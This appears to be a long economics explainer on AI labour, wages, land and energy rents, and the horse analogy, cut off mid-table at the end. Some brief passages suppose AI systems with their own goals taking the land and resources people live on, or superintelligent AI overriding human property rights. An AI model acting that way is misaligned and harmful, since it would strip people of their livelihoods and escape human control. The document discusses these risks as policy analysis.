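Barnett estimates a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years of January 2025, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are personal judgments, not results from a model. He thinks technology is still far from its limits, so the risk in the next 20 years comes mainly from AI systems multiplying faster than factories and railroads. While factories and railroads are temporarily scarce, their owners would collect the gains, so owning land would help much less.

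Barnett is also forecasting wages, not welfare. He thinks people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

A rough calculation shows how low the wage floor might be. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in energy at an average rate of 97 watts. Suppose an AI system could do the same job as this person on 50 watts, including the energy needed to build and replace its hardware. Competition would then push the wage toward the price of that energy, about 1,030 kilocalories a day, or roughly half of what the person eats.

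The result depends heavily on how efficient AI systems become. If the 50-watt system worked around the clock and replaced three people on eight-hour shifts, each person's wage would be worth only about 340 kilocalories a day. If it needed 1,000 watts to do one person's job, the wage would be worth about ten times the energy the person eats.

However, people need food, so what they can afford also depends on what else farmland could be used for. Suppose a plot of land can feed exactly one person and, purely for illustration, that solar panels on the same plot would produce ten times as much energy as the crop, or 970 watts. That is enough to run 19 of the 50-watt AI systems, each of which works as well as a person. A worker who wanted to rent the plot to grow food would have to outbid someone who could use it to run those systems. The worker's wage would pay for only about a twentieth of the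 plot, enough to grow about 100 kilocalories a day.

Solar panels also work on roofs and in deserts, where crops do not grow, and AI systems would probably fill the cheapest sites first. The example describes competition for farmland once those sites are full. Before then, competition would be less intense.

Someone who already owned the plot could still grow 2,000 kilocalories of food a day on it, no matter how much an AI company offered for the land.

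### The human reservation

Korinek and Stiglitz base a policy proposal on the fact that people start out owning some of the world's scarce resources. If people kept these resources, they could go on using them no matter how expensive the resources became. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation," a word that recalls the lands left to Native Americans, who later lost much of that land through sales.

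Energy needs a different arrangement because people use it up. Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving people a permanent right to a certain amount of energy, or an income that rises with the price of scarce resources. Suppose a household uses 1,000 watts and the price of energy rises tenfold. A fixed payment that once covered the whole bill would then buy only 100 watts, while a permanent right or a payment that rose with the price would still provide all 1,000.

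Korinek and Stiglitz expect that many people would sell their land if they could. One reason is that people may be less patient than AI systems. Suppose a plot earns 10 units a year forever. An owner who discounts the future at 5 percent a year values it at 10/0.05, or 200 units. An AI system that discounts at 2 percent values it at 500, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between. Another reason is that AI systems might make better use of the land. An AI system that could earn 30 units a year from the plot would pay up to 1,500 at the same 2 percent discount rate. Sellers might enjoy the money, but if they spent it, their children would have neither the land nor the proceeds.

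The two economists therefore think the law may have to limit people's right to sell scarce resources to AI systems. This comes close to making land inalienable, meaning that its owner may not sell it or give it away. But a rule that covered only sales to AI systems would still allow a few rich people to buy up everyone else's land. It also wouldn't help people who own no land to begin with.

A ban on sales also prevents trades that would benefit both sides. If the owner can earn 10 units a year from the plot and an AI system could earn 30, the ban wastes 20 units a year. Leasing could avoid most of this loss. The owner might rent out the plot for 25 units a year and negotiate a new price when the lease ends. But a thousand-year lease paid in advance is much the same as a sale, so the law would also have to limit the length of leases.

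The other common objection is that a ban is paternalistic. An owner may have a good reason to sell, such as paying for expensive medical treatment or making a better investment. But the usual defense of individual choice is weaker when the sale also affects the seller's descendants, who have no say in it.

Governments could avoid these problems with Korinek's other options, which are to pay everyone a regular subsistence income or to steer technology in directions that help people. An income is harder to sell than a plot of land, but it lasts only as long as someone is willing to pay it.

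### The dispute over selling galaxies

A debate in 2026 raised the same questions about property in space. In July, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which people live on a "citizen's dividend" while AI systems take over most office work in the 2030s. The dividend rises with the production of computing power, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Korinek and Stiglitz also propose a rising income, but theirs would follow the price of scarce resources. A dividend that follows computing power could fall behind the price of land.

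The dispute is about what happens after 2040, when people start to divide up other galaxies. This material was moved to an epilogue and a supplement out of concern that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. In the scenario's epilogue, people can sell their claims to space resources in exchange for property on Earth, so the people who are rich when superintelligence arrives can end up owning much of the universe.

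*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay from the same month, argues that nobody should be able to sell these claims. People soon tire of bigger mansions but may always want more years of life. If future people can use energy to keep their minds running, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The essay adds that if people expect their wealth at the moment of transition to fix their position forever, they will take reckless risks to get rich beforehand and oppose safety measures that might slow them down.

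The proposed ban would cover direct sales, the use of claims as collateral, and thousand-year leases. American law already has similar rules. People cannot sell their organs or sign away their Social Security benefits, and some trusts prevent beneficiaries from selling future payments. The essay's main warning comes from Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, where the government gave ordinary people shares in state companies. Most people sold their shares cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies.

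The scenario discusses making people wait before they can sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic. The essay replies that the law already forbids people from selling themselves into slavery, even willingly, and that selling a claim to one's own future is similar. This comparison is much stronger for someone selling their only claim, which they may need to stay alive, than for someone selling half of a galaxy they own.

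A reader in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that sales would be a problem. The reader argued that if everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, and that some people would keep their claims for religious or personal reasons. But a shortage of money could lower prices instead of limiting sales, as roughly happened in Russia, where people sold despite low prices.

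Another option is to hand out the resources gradually. The scenario suggests distributing 10 percent immediately, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium, and so on. People who sold their first share, or whose parents did, would get another chance. The essay favors a similar plan, but a reader pointed out that people could get more than their share by making copies of themselves. This would bring back Malthusian dynamics, because whoever multiplied fastest would get the most resources. One proposed fix is to count all copies of a person as one, but people could still have a great many children and raise them to share their goals.

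All these proposals depend on someone enforcing the rules. This is especially difficult in space, because news of a theft in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. The scenario's supplement suggests putting a superintelligent AI guard on every spacecraft sent to settle another star system, to stop the settlers from seizing other people's property. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The guard would have to be more powerful than anything else in its star system, and Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless designers could guarantee that the guard would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

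People's property would then depend on the good behavior of an AI system that they could not overpower. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge the same problem on Earth, noting in a footnote that their proposals assume superintelligent AI systems do not use their power to cancel people's property rights. The January 2026 essay *On Owning Galaxies* rejects that assumption and argues that expecting today's property rights to survive superintelligence shows a lack of imagination.

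## What measurements say about the scarcity and ownership of land and energy

Owners of land and mines already collect rent, so economists can estimate its share of world income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the natural resource share, the part of income paid for the use of natural resources, at about 5 percent. It relies on *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024), which finds that the share is below 5 percent and has shown no trend since 1970. Eden and Kuruc use about 3 percent in their own calculations. Wages make up about 60 percent of income, so if machine labor ended wages, today's resource income could replace at most a twelfth of them.

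### How economists estimate the resource share

Eden and Kuruc add up the rent on oil, gas, coal, metals, timber, cropland and pasture. For minerals and timber, they use the World Bank's yearly estimates. For farmland, they multiply the value of farm output by land's share of farming costs, which is 20 to 30 percent in US Department of Agriculture figures. If farms produced 4 percent of world output and land made up a quarter of their costs, the rent on farmland would be 1 percent of world output. The total is low partly because farming is now a small part of the world economy.

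Fossil fuels account for a disproportionate part of the share and most of its variation, but the income from them cannot last because their owners are selling off a finite stock. Forests and fisheries can provide income indefinitely if people take no more than grows back. Farmland and sunlight remain after use, so they suit a family that wants to live on rent for generations.

Eden and Kuruc deliberately leave out urban land. They argue that people can always make more of it by building on other land, and that a city plot gets its value from the buildings and people around it. This makes sense for the question they were asking, which was whether a larger population would be poorer because it had to share nature among more people. (They conclude that it would probably be richer. In their model, a population 1 percent larger eventually raises productivity by about 0.3 percent through extra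 ideas, and loses only about 0.03 percent by spreading resources more thinly.)

Leaving out urban land makes less sense for estimating what landowners could live on. People can build a new town, but they can't create another site in central Manhattan, and the owner of that site collects rent whatever the reason for its value. Trammell and Patel acknowledge in a note that the share is much higher with urban land included, so the 5 percent figure is a lower bound on the share of income that goes to landowners and mine owners together. But urban rent may be less secure than farm rent, because it lasts only as long as people and firms want to be close to each other, and robot factories might not need to be near a city.

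Urban rent is also hard to measure, because a buyer pays a single price for a plot and everything on it. One common method is to subtract the value of the building from the sale price. Suppose a house sells for $400,000 and would cost $300,000 to build new. An appraiser who thinks the building has lost a third of its value through age will value it at $200,000 and the land at $200,000. Another who thinks it has lost only a tenth will value the building at $270,000 and the land at $130,000. Neither can check the answer, because the land and the house are sold together. Farmland has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its price includes irrigation and drainage.

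The flat world average also hides changes within countries. Eden and Kuruc compare the United States, China and India and find that the resource share shrinks as a country develops. The world average could still stay flat if countries with high resource shares came to produce more of the world's output, as China and India have.

### How easily producers replace land and energy

Land's share of 3 or 5 percent comes from an economy that runs mostly on human labor. Whether that share would rise or fall as machine labor multiplies depends on the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs.

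Eden and Kuruc infer the elasticity from recent history. Since 1970 the world's labor and physical capital have grown much faster than its use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. Their formula for what this should have done to the resource share is

change in ln(φ/(1 − φ)) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × change in ln(E/X)

where φ is the resource share, E is the amount of resources in use, X is labor and capital combined, and σ is the elasticity. E/X has fallen, so an elasticity well below one should have pushed the share up. But the share has not moved, so the left side is zero, and σ must be about one. If it stays at one, resource owners will keep receiving about 3 percent of income however many machines people build.

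Eden and Kuruc also calculate that if resources became half as plentiful relative to labor and capital, the share would reach 30 percent only if the elasticity were 0.21 or lower, which they consider very unlikely. But machine labor could reduce the relative supply of resources by far more than half. The thresholds below come from applying their formula to larger reductions, with a starting share of 3 percent.

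| Growth in labor and capital per unit of resources | Elasticity at which the resource share reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.21 |
| 10-fold | 0.47 |
| 100-fold | 0.64 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.72 |

Fifty years of data might not be enough to distinguish an elasticity of 0.72 from an elasticity of one. At 0.72, a threefold rise in labor and capital per unit of resources would have raised the resource share only from 3 percent to about 4.5 percent, and swings in the price of oil could easily hide a change of that size. Eden and Kuruc say they have little confidence in what their method implies for populations much larger than today's. An economy with a thousand AI workers for every person is much further outside the data than anything they considered.

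*How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?* (Wilde, 2013) uses the timing of epidemics in pre-industrial England to measure what happened when labor became scarce. Plagues killed workers but left the land unchanged, and their timing had little to do with the state of the economy. The paper finds that the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs was significantly below one. In an economy like that, landowners would receive a growing share of income as machine workers multiplied.

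Wilde also finds that crowding led people to invent ways of saving land. When population density doubled from its level in 1500, the productivity of land grew by an extra 0.22 percent a year relative to the productivity of labor. At this rate, it would take about 315 years to make up for the halving of land per worker. AI systems might invent much faster than medieval farmers did, but they might also multiply much faster.

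How easily producers can substitute capital and labor for energy depends on how much time they have. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) uses annual US data to estimate that the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and a combination of capital and labor is 0.0044, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the short run, then, if fuel prices double, an airline burns almost as much fuel as before, and fuel's share of its income nearly doubles. For the United States as a whole, fossil energy's share of income was around 3 percent in 1949. It rose sharply when oil prices jumped in the 1970s and fell again between 1981 and the late 1990s.

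The share came back down partly because people learned to use less energy. Hassler and colleagues find that energy-saving technology improved much faster after the oil shocks, while the productivity of capital and labor tended to grow more slowly. They interpret this as inventors shifting their efforts toward saving whatever has become expensive. Producers who can hardly replace an input within a year may therefore be able to replace much of it within a few decades.

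How far this would go if fossil fuel kept getting scarcer is much less certain. In 2012 the three economists projected that energy would eventually take nearly half of all income, about ten times its postwar share. They projected this because, in their data, faster progress in saving energy seemed to slow progress in saving capital and labor by about as much. Under that trade-off, inventors keep working on both only if energy's share of income is about equal to the combined share of capital and labor. Adding an alternative source of energy to the model lowered the projection to just below 30 percent.

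A later version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), projected a little below 10 percent, and 100 percent if nobody invented ways to save energy. The journal version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), describes the long-run share as "modest." The same three people, working with the same basic idea, moved from a half to less than a tenth in seven years, so neither number deserves much weight. Their finding that energy is hard to replace quickly and easier to replace slowly is more reliable.

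The resource share may therefore depend on how fast automation happens. If machine labor multiplies over several decades, inventors may keep the share low. If it multiplies within a few years, the near-zero elasticity is the better guide, and energy owners could collect a very large share until technology catches up.

Only part of that money would be rent. A chart by Krusell shows that the total US energy bill was mostly between 6 and 12 percent of GDP from 1970 to 2015, well above the resource share for the whole world. Much of the bill pays for drilling, refineries, power plants and wires, which people can expand, and only the remainder goes to the owner of the oil field.

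### How much energy there is

People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, so human use is about 0.01 percent of that. Korinek and Stiglitz's figure of 0.1 percent is roughly ten times too high, but the error changes their timeline by only six years. If energy use doubled every two years, it would equal incoming sunlight after about 26 years (thirteen doublings) instead of 20 (ten doublings).

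People could use only part of that sunlight. About half of it reaches the Earth's surface, less than a third of which is land, and an ordinary solar panel turns about a fifth of the light it receives into electricity. Panels covering all the world's land would therefore produce about 5,000 terawatts. The table shows how long growth could continue before energy use reached each limit.

| Limit | Multiple of today's use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
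|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,650 | 307 | 35 |
| Solar panels on all land | 250 | 187 | 21 |
| Solar panels on 1% of land | 2.5 | 31 | 3.5 |

At 3 percent growth a year, nobody alive today would see even the second limit reached. An economy in which robots build more robots might grow 30 percent a year, which would be far faster than anything on record. At that rate, solar panels would cover 1 percent of the world's land, an area about the size of Mongolia, in less than four years, and all the world's land in 21. People would be competing for land long before they ran out of sunlight.

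So far there is hardly any competition for sunny land. Trammell and Patel report that pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre. A solar farm can produce very roughly 300,000 kilowatt-hours per acre each year, worth $9,000 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if a Montana site produced only half as much, a year's electricity would be worth several times the price of the land. Panels, wires and installation make up nearly all the cost of solar power. The owner of sunny land earns little from the sun because so many other people own sunny land too. That would change only when builders had used up most of the cheap sites.

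Nuclear energy does not depend on sunlight, so it could raise the limit on energy use. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and beyond some point that heat would make the Earth too hot to live on. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* uses simple models of this waste heat and finds a path on which growth continues for perhaps a thousand years or more. It presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. Part of its case is that people have repeatedly learned to use less of a scarce resource or switch to another, while resource prices stayed fairly stable.

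Trammell and Patel expect the natural resource share to rise to 100 percent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but they think it may stay low for a long time first. A whole generation could therefore lose its wages to machines before land became scarce enough for rent to replace them.

### Telling a shortage from lasting scarcity

AI is already raising the price of some things that ordinary people buy. Data centers need so much memory that less is left for phones and computers. This is the kind of competition that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. The market research firm IDC forecast a rise of about 29 percent in the average smartphone price for 2026 as a whole, Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026. But factories can make more memory chips, so high prices should eventually increase supply. Until then, the extra money goes to the owners of the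 existing factories.

Electricity bills are under the same pressure. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest, and customers cover the cost through their bills. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $329, the most the rules allowed, for the year beginning in June 2026, in large part because of expected demand from data centers. Here, too, people can build more power plants and transmission lines, but that takes years, and households have to pay their bills in the meantime.

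Only part of the value of the land under a data center lasts. A developer may pay many times the price of farmland for a plot beside a large power line, but much of that premium is temporary quasi-rent on the power connection. The lasting value comes from being close to something that nobody can move or copy, such as a river for cooling or a large city whose users want fast responses.

The rental price of chips has recently behaved more like that of land than economists would expect. In a 2026 podcast episode, Patel pointed out that an H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though the world had far more chips, and better ones. He attributed this to better AI models, which make an hour of computing time more valuable. In earlier decades, by contrast, computing took a falling share of spending even as the number of transistors in the world grew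 at least a trillionfold. Trammell, a guest on the same episode, described this as people running out of valuable uses for computation almost as fast as engineers made it cheaper.

If new uses keep appearing faster than factories can add chips, chip owners could go on earning high returns for many years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) goes further and argues that computing hardware and robots will be the main bottleneck in an automated economy, with a share of income that rises toward 100 percent. Owning land would then protect people very little. But the paper's model has only three inputs: physical capital, human thinking and AI. It leaves out land and raw materials, so hardware ends up with all the income by construction. The argument is more convincing as a description of the first few decades, while land and energy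 are still cheap compared with chips, than of where growth eventually stops.

A high price by itself does not show that something is permanently scarce. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) compares how much the prices of different goods move from year to year. Natural resource prices are about as volatile as the US stock market, but the most volatile prices on its list are those of coffee, cocoa and sugar, which farmers can grow more of. Over periods of a century or more, the prices of oil, coal, lead, zinc and copper show no clear trend, although fossil fuel prices have risen by 1 to 2 percent a year since the Second World War.

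Comparing the price of a resource with the cost of producing one more unit is more informative. Conventional oil, such as Saudi Arabia's, costs a small fraction of its price to pump, so most of what the buyer pays is rent. The rent on metals is probably much smaller, because they are expensive to mine and refine. A copper mine and an oil field with the same sales could therefore leave their owners with very different incomes.

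Even a large rent need not make the owner richer over time. An owner can pump oil now and invest the money, or leave it in the ground to sell later. Waiting is more profitable only if the price is likely to rise faster than the interest rate. When all owners reason this way, the price of cheaply extracted oil should rise at about the rate of interest. Hassler and colleagues find that the postwar figures fit this rule fairly well when compared with safe investments, which earned about 2 percent a year. Stocks earned considerably more, so an owner who sold early and bought shares would have done better than one who kept the oil.

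### Who owns the land, the minerals and the machines

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Higher land prices would not protect these people, and would hurt those who rent their homes.

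In the poorer half of the population, most people who own anything own part of a house, and real estate makes up about half of the group's wealth. Very little of that wealth is in acreage, so it may offer less protection if land becomes scarce than it first appears to. The median US house costs $411,000, which would buy almost 450 acres of Montana pasture. At the same price per acre, the ground under a house on a quarter-acre lot would be worth about $230. The rest of the price pays for the building and for being near other people.

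Trammell and Patel expect a house's building and location both to matter less in an automated economy. The building wears out, and robots may be able to put up a better one cheaply. People who no longer commute may also pay less to live near jobs. Trammell and Patel think the very rich might compete for the world's most beautiful beach but will not want ordinary houses around Kansas City.

This forecast about tastes could be wrong. People might still pay a lot to live near their friends or in a lively city, and Korinek and Stiglitz worried about rich owners pushing workers out of such places. The statistics count both the house in Kansas City and the house by the beach as real estate, but automation could easily make one owner poor and the other rich.

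A home also protects its owner whatever its price, because someone who owns a house outright can keep living there however high rents climb. The owner still needs money for repairs and taxes. If land prices rose a hundredfold and the local government taxed property at its market value, an owner without wages might have to sell.

The property most likely to gain from automation, at least at first, belongs to far fewer people. In 2023 US households owned publicly traded stock in these proportions:

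| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

On average, a household in the top 1 percent owns 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 from these figures, and think the true value is well above that because holdings within the top 1 percent are also very unequal. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated because most people cannot buy shares in them. These companies' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The concentration of company ownership matters for natural resources too, because companies own many of the world's mines and oil leases and much of its commercial land.

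Unlike houses and shares, underground minerals belong to the state in most countries, though in the United States a private landowner can own the oil beneath a field. Where the state owns the minerals, citizens own them in a sense, but they cannot sell their part or demand the income, and how much they receive depends on their government.

Trammell and Patel, citing the economist Thomas Piketty, report that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources and that foreign ownership is common across the developing world. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones mostly by combining cheap labor with imported machines, and that route closes if machines can run without workers. Some countries may still gain from energy, as the Gulf states do when American companies build data centers there to be near the oil. But at natural resources' current share of world income, the poorest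 countries would receive only about 5 percent of that income in rent even if they owned every mine, forest and farm on Earth.

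## The fall in the number of working horses

No other large workforce has lost its jobs to machines as completely as horses did. Horses also owned nothing, so they had no rent to live on when their work lost its value. Writers on AI often cite horses as a warning of what machine labor could do to people.

### The rise and fall in numbers

For most of the nineteenth century, better machines went along with more horses. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, puts the US horse population at 4.3 million in 1840. By 1900 the country had more than 21 million horses and mules, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

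Railroads replaced stagecoaches but created new work for horses near the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by Tim H on the forum LessWrong, gives an English example. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830. By 1833, after the railway had opened, only one was left. But trains carried far more goods than coaches had, and horses had to haul those goods to and from the stations. The number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

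The internal combustion engine ended this growth because it could handle both long and short hauls and pull a plow. Horse numbers fell first in cities. The number of American horses living off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

Published figures for the US peak differ because they cover different animals. Farms had just over 25 million horses and mules in 1920, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). Another 2.1 million lived elsewhere, which gives the usual total of about 27 million. The true peak probably came slightly earlier and was closer to 29 million, since Olmstead and Rhode count 26.7 million on farms alone in 1918. The usual figure of 3 million for 1960 covers only farm animals, so the number of horses and mules on farms fell by about 89 percent between 1918 and 1960.

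The economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison between horses and people. In an article based on testimony to Congress, Leontief (1979) used horses to show that rising output per worker can be misleading. If a farm brings in the same harvest with fewer horses every year, the harvest per horse keeps rising until no horses are left. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had on farms.

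Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, states the economics more exactly. There was always some wage at which every horse could have kept working, but that wage did not pay for the horse's feed, let alone for breeding a replacement. (A horse's wage here means what its work was worth to its owner.)

This is also why comparative advantage did not save horses. In an example from Tim H, a horse can either plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing because it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse plows for a day, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than a day's upkeep for the horse, the farmer is better off without the horse.

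### The land that grew horse feed

A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year and also needed pasture. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that between 1880 and 1920, horses and mules ate the crops from about 27 percent of the cropland that American farmers harvested. The cropland used to feed them peaked at 93 million acres in 1915, then fell to 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Farm horses and mules also used about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, most of which later went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

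Tractors ran on petroleum, so a farmer who replaced horses with a tractor could sell the crops the horses used to eat. Farmers' use of the kind of power that horses supplied almost quadrupled between 1920 and 1960, but by 1960 nearly all of it came from tractors.

| Year | Horsepower from horses and mules (millions) | Horsepower from tractors (millions) | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
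| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Many farmers were fond of their horses, but the historian Matthew Lowenstein argues in an interview with the Hoover Institution that people did not value horses enough to keep using so much land to feed them. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to have the same incentive to take the resources that people live on. In his version of the analogy, AI systems correspond to the farmers, whereas in Leontief's they correspond to the tractors and people still own the farm.

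The farmers did not keep all the gain. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra land almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s. This resembles Ricardo's example of better manure, in which a larger harvest reduced the landlords' rent.

### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed by freeing land. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, while a horse could still plow as much as before. A reader of Tim H's essay asked why the value of a horse's work would have fallen even faster than the price of its feed.

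Feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Tim H suggests that tractors did not reduce the cost of shelter, veterinary care or the farmer's time. The farmer's time alone was a large expense. In 1944 Americans still spent 792 million hours looking after farm horses and mules, equal to the work of about 400,000 people working full time.

Suppose early tractors cut both the value of a horse's work and the cost of its feed by 30 percent (an invented figure), and better tractors then cut the value of its work a little more.

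| Per horse, per year | Before tractors | Early tractors | Better tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Feed | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Shelter and care | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Left for the owner | 20 | 5 | −5 |

If raising a colt costs 150 and the horse earns its owner 200 over ten years of work, breeding is profitable before tractors arrive. With early tractors, the horse earns only 50 over those ten years, so a farmer who already has a horse will keep it, but nobody will raise another. With better tractors, even keeping the horse loses money.

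In the United States, the price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, was less than half as high in 1925 as in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one fell by 10 percent and stayed there, the number of colts per horse fell by about 7 to 9 percent. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the horse population.

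Cheap feed and cheap horses slowed the switch from horses to tractors, especially in the South, where horse prices halved in the early 1920s, just as tractors suited to cotton were appearing. In 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, while fewer than 5 percent had a tractor and neither horses nor mules. But as early as the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power, so the number still at work made their prospects look much better than they were.

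Feed prices could also fall only so far. Another reader of the essay pointed out that cattle and sheep would eat much of the hay that horses no longer needed. A farmer would not grow horse feed if the same land could earn more from milk or beef.

### How far the comparison holds for people

For people to end up like horses, machines would have to replace them in nearly all their work, and the remaining work would have to be worth less than their upkeep. People would also have to have no other income and no control over whether a new generation was born. The comparison holds better for work and wages than for other income and births.

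The tractor replaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving the labor of at least 1.7 million farm workers, or about 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Many of these people could find work away from farms, but horses could not, because engines were also taking over hauling in the cities.

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that this difference will continue to protect people. Two kinds of workers are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by a similar factor at everything horses did. An AI system might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. In that case people can produce more by specializing, as in Trammell and Korinek's comparison with immigrants. Tabarrok accepts that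 wages could still fall if the price of what people make drops faster than their output rises.

He also points out that people can use new technology, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. But investors have to choose between giving equipment to people and building machines that need no people. In the discussion of the horse essay, Tim H sketches a model of this choice:

Y = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

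Here L is human labor, K_h is the equipment people use, K_r is fully automated machinery, and A_h and A_r are the productivities of the two methods. Investors divide equipment between the methods until it earns the same return in both. If α is two-thirds, wages fall unless A_h grows at least a third as fast as A_r. For example, if A_h grows by 2 percent a year and A_r by 10 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year, even though the technology people use is improving.

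Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on what people want from one another. They say customers want human beings in areas such as bars, sports, teaching and therapy. Their other examples of human strengths, such as common sense and useful new ideas, were more convincing in 2015 than they are now.

Albrecht argues that demand for human labor would fall to zero only if human work disappeared from everything people buy. Demand for labor depends on how much people spend, what they spend it on, and how much human work goes into each purchase. A cup of coffee, for example, contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and the other 15 percent goes to things like elder care and live performance, in which human labor makes up at least 30 percent of the cost. Labor then still receives at least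 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending.

Albrecht also gives evidence that spending tends to move toward human work. As goods became cheaper, Americans shifted their spending to services, which now account for about two-thirds of it and pay a larger share of their revenue to workers than goods producers do. Industries that buy the most software pay 67 percent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 percent in industries that buy the least.

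The test should be whether wages cover upkeep, as in Clark's version, not whether demand for labor falls to zero. Demand for horses never fell to zero. The United States still had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, nearly all of them for recreation, so by Albrecht's definition their labor never collapsed. If labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to grow more than 13-fold to keep total wages at their current level. That growth is possible with machine labor, but the accounting does not guarantee it. The 4.5 percent is also a minimum only if the assumed 15 percent and 30 percent are right.

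The cost of supporting a person might fall further than the cost of keeping a horse did. Tim H acknowledges that AI could make almost everything people buy cheaper, including care and construction, whereas tractors mainly made feed cheaper. Land for housing and crops is an exception. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of running an AI system, they may not cover living costs even when goods are cheap.

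The comparison with horses is weakest for income from sources other than work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Voters could redistribute income to people who own nothing. Revolt seems a weaker safeguard, because machines that can do most other jobs could probably also do the work of police and soldiers. Ownership protects only people who own enough, and many own little or nothing.

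People also decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas owners decided whether horses bred. In 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings, which cannot breed, and only 129,000 stallions. The population fell mainly because breeders stopped producing colts. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. High prices for land and housing could still lead couples to have fewer children, even though the decision is their own.

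### What the horses did not own

Around 1915 a typical farm horse lived off about three acres of cropland and three of pasture. Suppose the law had given each horse ownership of those six acres, with a trustee to manage them. Tractors would still have destroyed the value of the horse's work, but the land would have grown as much hay and oats as before, so the horse could have lived without working.

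No horse owned property, so the history cannot show whether property would have saved them. It shows only what happened to workers who depended entirely on what their work was worth to someone else. Nor does it show whether farmers would have respected horses' ownership of land once they wanted that land for wheat or cattle.

The nearest thing to a test is the public land where wild horses live. The Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act of 1971 protects these horses and burros (donkeys) on federal land in the West. The Bureau of Land Management, the main agency responsible for them, mapped where the animals lived at the time and now manages herds on only part of that land. The figures below come from the bureau's *Herd Area and Herd Management Area Statistics* (2026) and two of its web pages archived in 2017, including *Myths and Facts*.

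| | Early 1970s | 2016–17 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
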